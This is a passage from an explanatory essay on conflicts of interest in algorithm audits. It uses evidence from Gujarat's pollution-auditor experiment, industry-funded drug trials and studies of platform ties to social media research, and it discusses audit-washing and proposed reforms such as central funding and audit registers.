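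These studies compare auditors who may have differed in other ways. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) instead reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, compared with ten under the EU's Digital Services Act.

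In practice the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. Half of them, chosen at random, spent two years under a reformed system.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random |
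| Payment | Plant, about 24,000 rupees | Central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on accuracy | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| False reports that a reading was within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

To score each auditor, Duflo and colleagues calculated a gap for every pollutant:

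gap = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / standard deviation of the engineers' readings

If the auditor reports 190 units, the engineers measure 250 and the standard deviation is 100, the gap is −0.6. In the ordinary system the average gap was −0.30, so auditors made plants look cleaner than they were. Auditors in the reformed system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed at least half of that gap. Their plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

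In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both the original and the reformed rules at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the reformed rules. The bias therefore came largely from the rules, and changing them could reduce it without replacing the auditors.

Applying this to algorithms requires some caution. The reform changed assignment, payment, checking and rewards together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment. Auditors of news feeds also often lack a legal limit and a standard instrument, which in pollution audits let a second team repeat the measurement at the same spot a few days later and compare it with the limit. Gujarat's auditors competed for clients on price, which university researchers do not. The experiment is strong evidence about commercial auditors hired by the firms they audit, such as those under Local Law 144 and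 Article 37, but weaker evidence about academics who take no money.

### What drug trials suggest

Medical research is a closer comparison for academics. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* that a manufacturer's sponsorship leads to more favourable results and conclusions than other funding does. They wrote the review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. It drew on 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

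An earlier version of the review, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (2012), reports that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to have a positive outcome. If half of independently funded trials favoured a treatment, about 66% of industry-funded ones would. However, only five of 11 studies of surgical research found a significant link between sponsorship and positive results.

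Partial independence may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with some company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

These comparisons don't prove that money changed any scientist's judgement, because companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. But Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for flaws in trial design could not explain the difference. They also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies, though that finding is based on only six papers.

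A reader who finds no fault with an algorithm audit's methods therefore cannot rule out an effect of sponsorship. The size of the effect in drug trials cannot be assumed to hold for audits. Reviewers can count favourable results across thousands of drug trials because the trials follow similar designs, but algorithm audits are too few and too varied for such a count.

### Frank auditors and future access

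Some auditors do criticise the firms that hire them. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their final report, in 2020, called some of the company's decisions about posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, says the two auditors showed the necessary independence.

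This is a counterexample to the claim that a paid auditor must be biased, but it does not show how often paid auditors are this frank. The public sees only the audits that firms release. In the survey, 30% of first- and second-party auditors said they disclosed their results half the time or less.

Auditors who refuse a fee may still feel pressure from the platform, because academics may value data more than money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers who use a platform's API may hesitate to publish results from scraped data because they fear losing access. They don't count the papers that researchers held back, which would be hard to do. But the fear is reasonable when terms like Meta's let the company end access for any reason.

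### How firms narrow the question

An auditor can judge the evidence fairly and still mislead the public if the firm has kept questions it finds awkward out of the audit. Young and colleagues made this complaint about the first pymetrics audit. Raji and colleagues also wrote that pymetrics compromised the audit's independence by helping to frame the audit's questions.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report a more recent example, Meta's pilot with the Center for Open Science, in which four research teams will receive data about teenage users but may not request the content those teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own research had suggested that content matters. Material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with concerns about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without access to content, the four teams could miss a harm of this kind even if they analyse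 their data perfectly.

Every audit has to leave something out, however, and a vague question can be worse than a narrow one. Raji and colleagues themselves advise auditors to ask whether a platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. A precise question gives an auditor less room to reach the verdict the client wants. A narrow scope is therefore not in itself a sign of influence, but readers need to know who narrowed it and what the audit excluded.

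Auditors with no commercial ties can also overlook an important question. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests facial recognition software that companies submit. For years it did not measure whether the software worked equally well for different groups. It did so in 2019, after the outside audit *Gender Shades* had exposed such differences in commercial products, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

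### How firms favour friendly researchers

A firm can influence research without persuading anyone to change a conclusion, by supporting scientists whose interests already suit it and ignoring the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. Their example is drug companies that funded only scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe. With that funding, many of these scientists became leaders in their field.

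Suppose 50 researchers study why users share false news and 50 study how ranking algorithms spread it, and each publishes one paper a year. Platforms then support 20 of the researchers who study users, which lets each of those 20 publish two papers a year. The share of papers about users rises from 50% to 58%, even though every researcher is working honestly.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure how common such support is. They collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted funding, employment and joint research from the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules.

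- At least one author had a tie in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles revealed one.
- Among 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.
- Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie. The best-connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.
- Academic editors with a tie handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor.

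The researchers estimate that only about one article in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This figure is less certain than the others because the researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who allowed journals to name them.

The articles with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. Research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks showed no clear difference. This pattern fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that puts the responsibility on users.

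However, the study did not test whether researchers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to platforms. It also cannot show whether companies steer scientists towards certain topics or support those who have already chosen them. Successful scientists may also attract more offers. The definition of a tie is broad, since joint work with a Google employee counts even if the article is about Facebook.

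But when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The team disclosed some distant ties of its own, including to a research centre that had received money from Microsoft.

Many of the 295 articles are not algorithm audits, so the study cannot show that any particular audit is biased. It does suggest that platforms seeking well-known academic partners, and journals seeking reviewers for those partners' work, will often choose from the same small, well-connected group. The chosen team can still be mixed, as it was for Meta's 2020 election study.

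### Audit-washing

Critics say a company is audit-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, when it uses a weak audit to claim credit for good conduct. The German Marshall Fund cites as an example the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires of companies that have violated users' privacy. One assessment of Google suggested perfect compliance, yet during the same period several courts ruled against the company, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping law. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, not an outside standard.

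Passing an audit can bring a firm good publicity, and Goodman and Trehu (2023) note in *Algorithmic Auditing* that it can also be a condition for immunity from legal liability. A firm with more to gain from an audit has more reason to look for an easy one.

Even a harsh audit can help a firm's image when the firm does not act on it. After Murphy and Cacace's report, Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not "every change they call for". Civil rights groups that had pressed for the audit were sceptical because the report contained no definite commitments from the company. In the survey, 80% of the auditors who responded had recommended changes that a firm did not make, and 65% said they could not get firms to commit to fixing problems by a set date.

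Companies can do this without a cooperative auditor. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a test method it attributed to the ACLU. The claim did not cover the company's collection of people's photographs, for which it faced legal action in several places.

Ending cooperation would therefore not stop audit-washing. Auditors can reduce it by limiting how the firm may advertise their work, as the second agreement with pymetrics did, and by publishing a list of what they did not examine. Neither measure forces the firm to fix anything, which usually takes a regulator or a court.

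### Do cooperative studies crowd out adversarial ones?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that some rules meant to improve science favour research that platforms help to run. Journals prefer large experiments, and only a platform can easily change the feeds of millions of people. Journals also prefer shared data, but API terms often forbid outsiders from sharing theirs. Some advocates of preregistration consider it unsuitable for existing data, which may be all that an outsider can get. Journals routinely waive ethical approval for experiments that companies conduct on their users, which makes it impossible for university researchers to repeat them.

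The 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues offers some support. They found that articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as others, counting academic citations, news coverage and policy documents. Better data or a company's publicity could explain this as easily as unfair treatment of independent work. But articles on how platforms work, a subject with few industry ties, received about twice as many citations each as articles on sharing misinformation, which points the other way.

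Neither result shows that cooperative research has led to less adversarial research, and the two can strengthen each other. *Gender Shades* needed no help from the companies it examined, and it led NIST to ask a better question in tests companies had agreed to. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann have argued for both approaches. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, they deliberately used only the access any advertiser has, so that the public would not have to depend on regulators with limited capacity or on platforms policing themselves. A year later they proposed letting auditors query the relevance estimator.

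Audits that depend on a platform seem most likely to crowd out independent ones when a regulator or journal treats the platform's help as a requirement for good evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that editors stop automatically preferring a large study with a high risk of bias to a smaller independent one.

### The case for cooperation

Raji and colleagues are among the sharpest critics of paid audits, yet they call lack of access the greatest weakness in the auditing of algorithms. They compared established audit systems in fields such as finance, food safety and nursing homes, and found that all of them gave auditors access to confidential information. Auditors can have such access and remain independent, but the terms of access can threaten their independence, for example if a nursing home can choose its inspector and cancel the visit.

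In the survey, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked necessary data or technical details, while no first-party auditor did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that some data are available only through collaboration, and they reject an absolute barrier between companies and universities. They want journals to enforce disclosure of ties, and reviewers to ask whether company scientists saw the results first and could have dropped an unwelcome project.

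Contracts can protect an auditor's right to publish unwelcome findings, as both agreements with pymetrics did, but a researcher may still be unwilling to risk losing future access by publishing them.

Adversarial auditors can also be wrong. A careless outsider could blame a platform's algorithm for an uneven audience that resulted from rival bids or the advertiser's own choices. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* notes that an advertiser who chooses to optimize for clicks may reach an uneven audience if one group is more likely to click.

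Outsiders also choose which systems to test, but only from those they can reach, and a public feed is easier to reach than a bank's lending model. They may begin with a platform they already suspect, and a striking result helps a reporter's or young academic's career more than a finding of no difference. The proportion of adversarial audits that find harm is therefore weak evidence of how common harm is.

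One advantage of adversarial audits over cooperative ones is that the target may scrutinise them more closely. A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives the target of each investigation the full methods, data and code. The target has every reason to look for mistakes, and any it finds will make the final story stronger. A firm that has helped with an audit has less reason to challenge a flattering result, so a cooperative study that favours the firm needs a sceptical outside reviewer more than most.

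### Should the person who runs a test vouch for it?

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who designs and runs the tests may lack the "critical distance" to judge how rigorous they were. The critics discussed so far, by contrast, assume that an impartial auditor should do the testing. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues would rather have the firm test its own system and submit the evidence to an outside auditor, who checks it against published criteria. Financial auditors similarly check accounts that a company has prepared.

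Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under New York's hiring law. They cover how impact ratios are calculated, how the firm assesses risks, and whether someone at the firm is responsible for them. One criterion requires the vendor to justify what it counts as a good outcome.

Suppose a vendor counts interview invitations, and 30% of women and 30% of men receive one. The impact ratio is 1. If 6% of the women and 10% of the men are hired, the ratio based on hires is 0.6. An auditor who chose to count invitations might defend that choice and be slower to ask about hires than someone reviewing another person's work.

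The argument has merit, since researchers are rarely the best critics of their own methods. But the proposed solution leaves the computation and the raw data with the firm, and omissions there are the hardest for outsiders to notice. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

They also have a commercial interest, which they disclose. All of them work for BABL AI, which has used this framework for paid audits under the New York law since 2022. They nonetheless acknowledge that firms can shop around for a lenient auditor, and that an auditing company puts its business at risk if it adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires.

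In the Gujarat experiment, auditors took the readings, and engineers with no stake in the auditors' results repeated a sample of them. Algorithm audits could separate testing from checking in the same way, without giving the tests back to the platform. One outside team could write and run the queries, and a second could repeat some of them without warning and review the analysis. This would cost more, and the platform would have to give both teams access.

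### Changing the institutions

If the arrangement produces much of the bias, changing the arrangement should help more than looking for unusually honest auditors. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be little better than an internal one if the firm picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and faces few consequences. They propose several reforms:

- **Payment and selection:** A regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay, as in Gujarat.
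- **Oversight:** A board would set rules on independence and discipline auditors who broke them. The model is the body that the United States created in 2002 to supervise financial auditors, after the energy company Enron had hidden its losses with its auditor's help.
- **Accreditation:** Auditors would train and qualify under common standards. Journalists, law firms and campaign groups could qualify as well as academics.
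- **Publication:** Every audit report would go into a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers.
- **Complaints:** A national system would collect reports of harm and help regulators decide what to audit.

The register would make it harder for a firm to hide or misdescribe a result, and the complaints system would give affected people some influence over what an audit studies. Complaints are also biased, because some groups are less likely to report problems. A regulator would therefore have to seek out people who had not complained.

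The evidence for these reforms varies in strength. Studies of financial auditing found that inspections by the new board improved audits and drove weaker auditors out of the market. In food safety, inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the rules, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made them more consistent. The case for forcing firms to change auditors regularly is less clear, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but lacks the previous one's knowledge of the client. On a large platform, a new auditor might need months to learn how the data fit together. Raji and colleagues point out that the reforms may work only together, since better access may achieve little if the auditor is not independent.

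Auditors are wary of some of these ideas. In the survey, formal accreditation and a central body to oversee AI systems were among the lowest priorities for regulation, and 73% of respondents preferred to divide the work among specialised agencies. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that accreditation could shut out journalists and community groups, who have exposed many of the best-known harms. One compromise would be to require accreditation only for audits the law demands and let anyone conduct and publish adversarial ones.

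A central fund would also need legal force. In Gujarat the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, so plants had good reason to accept the auditor they were given. A platform that had volunteered for an audit could withdraw if it disliked the auditor.
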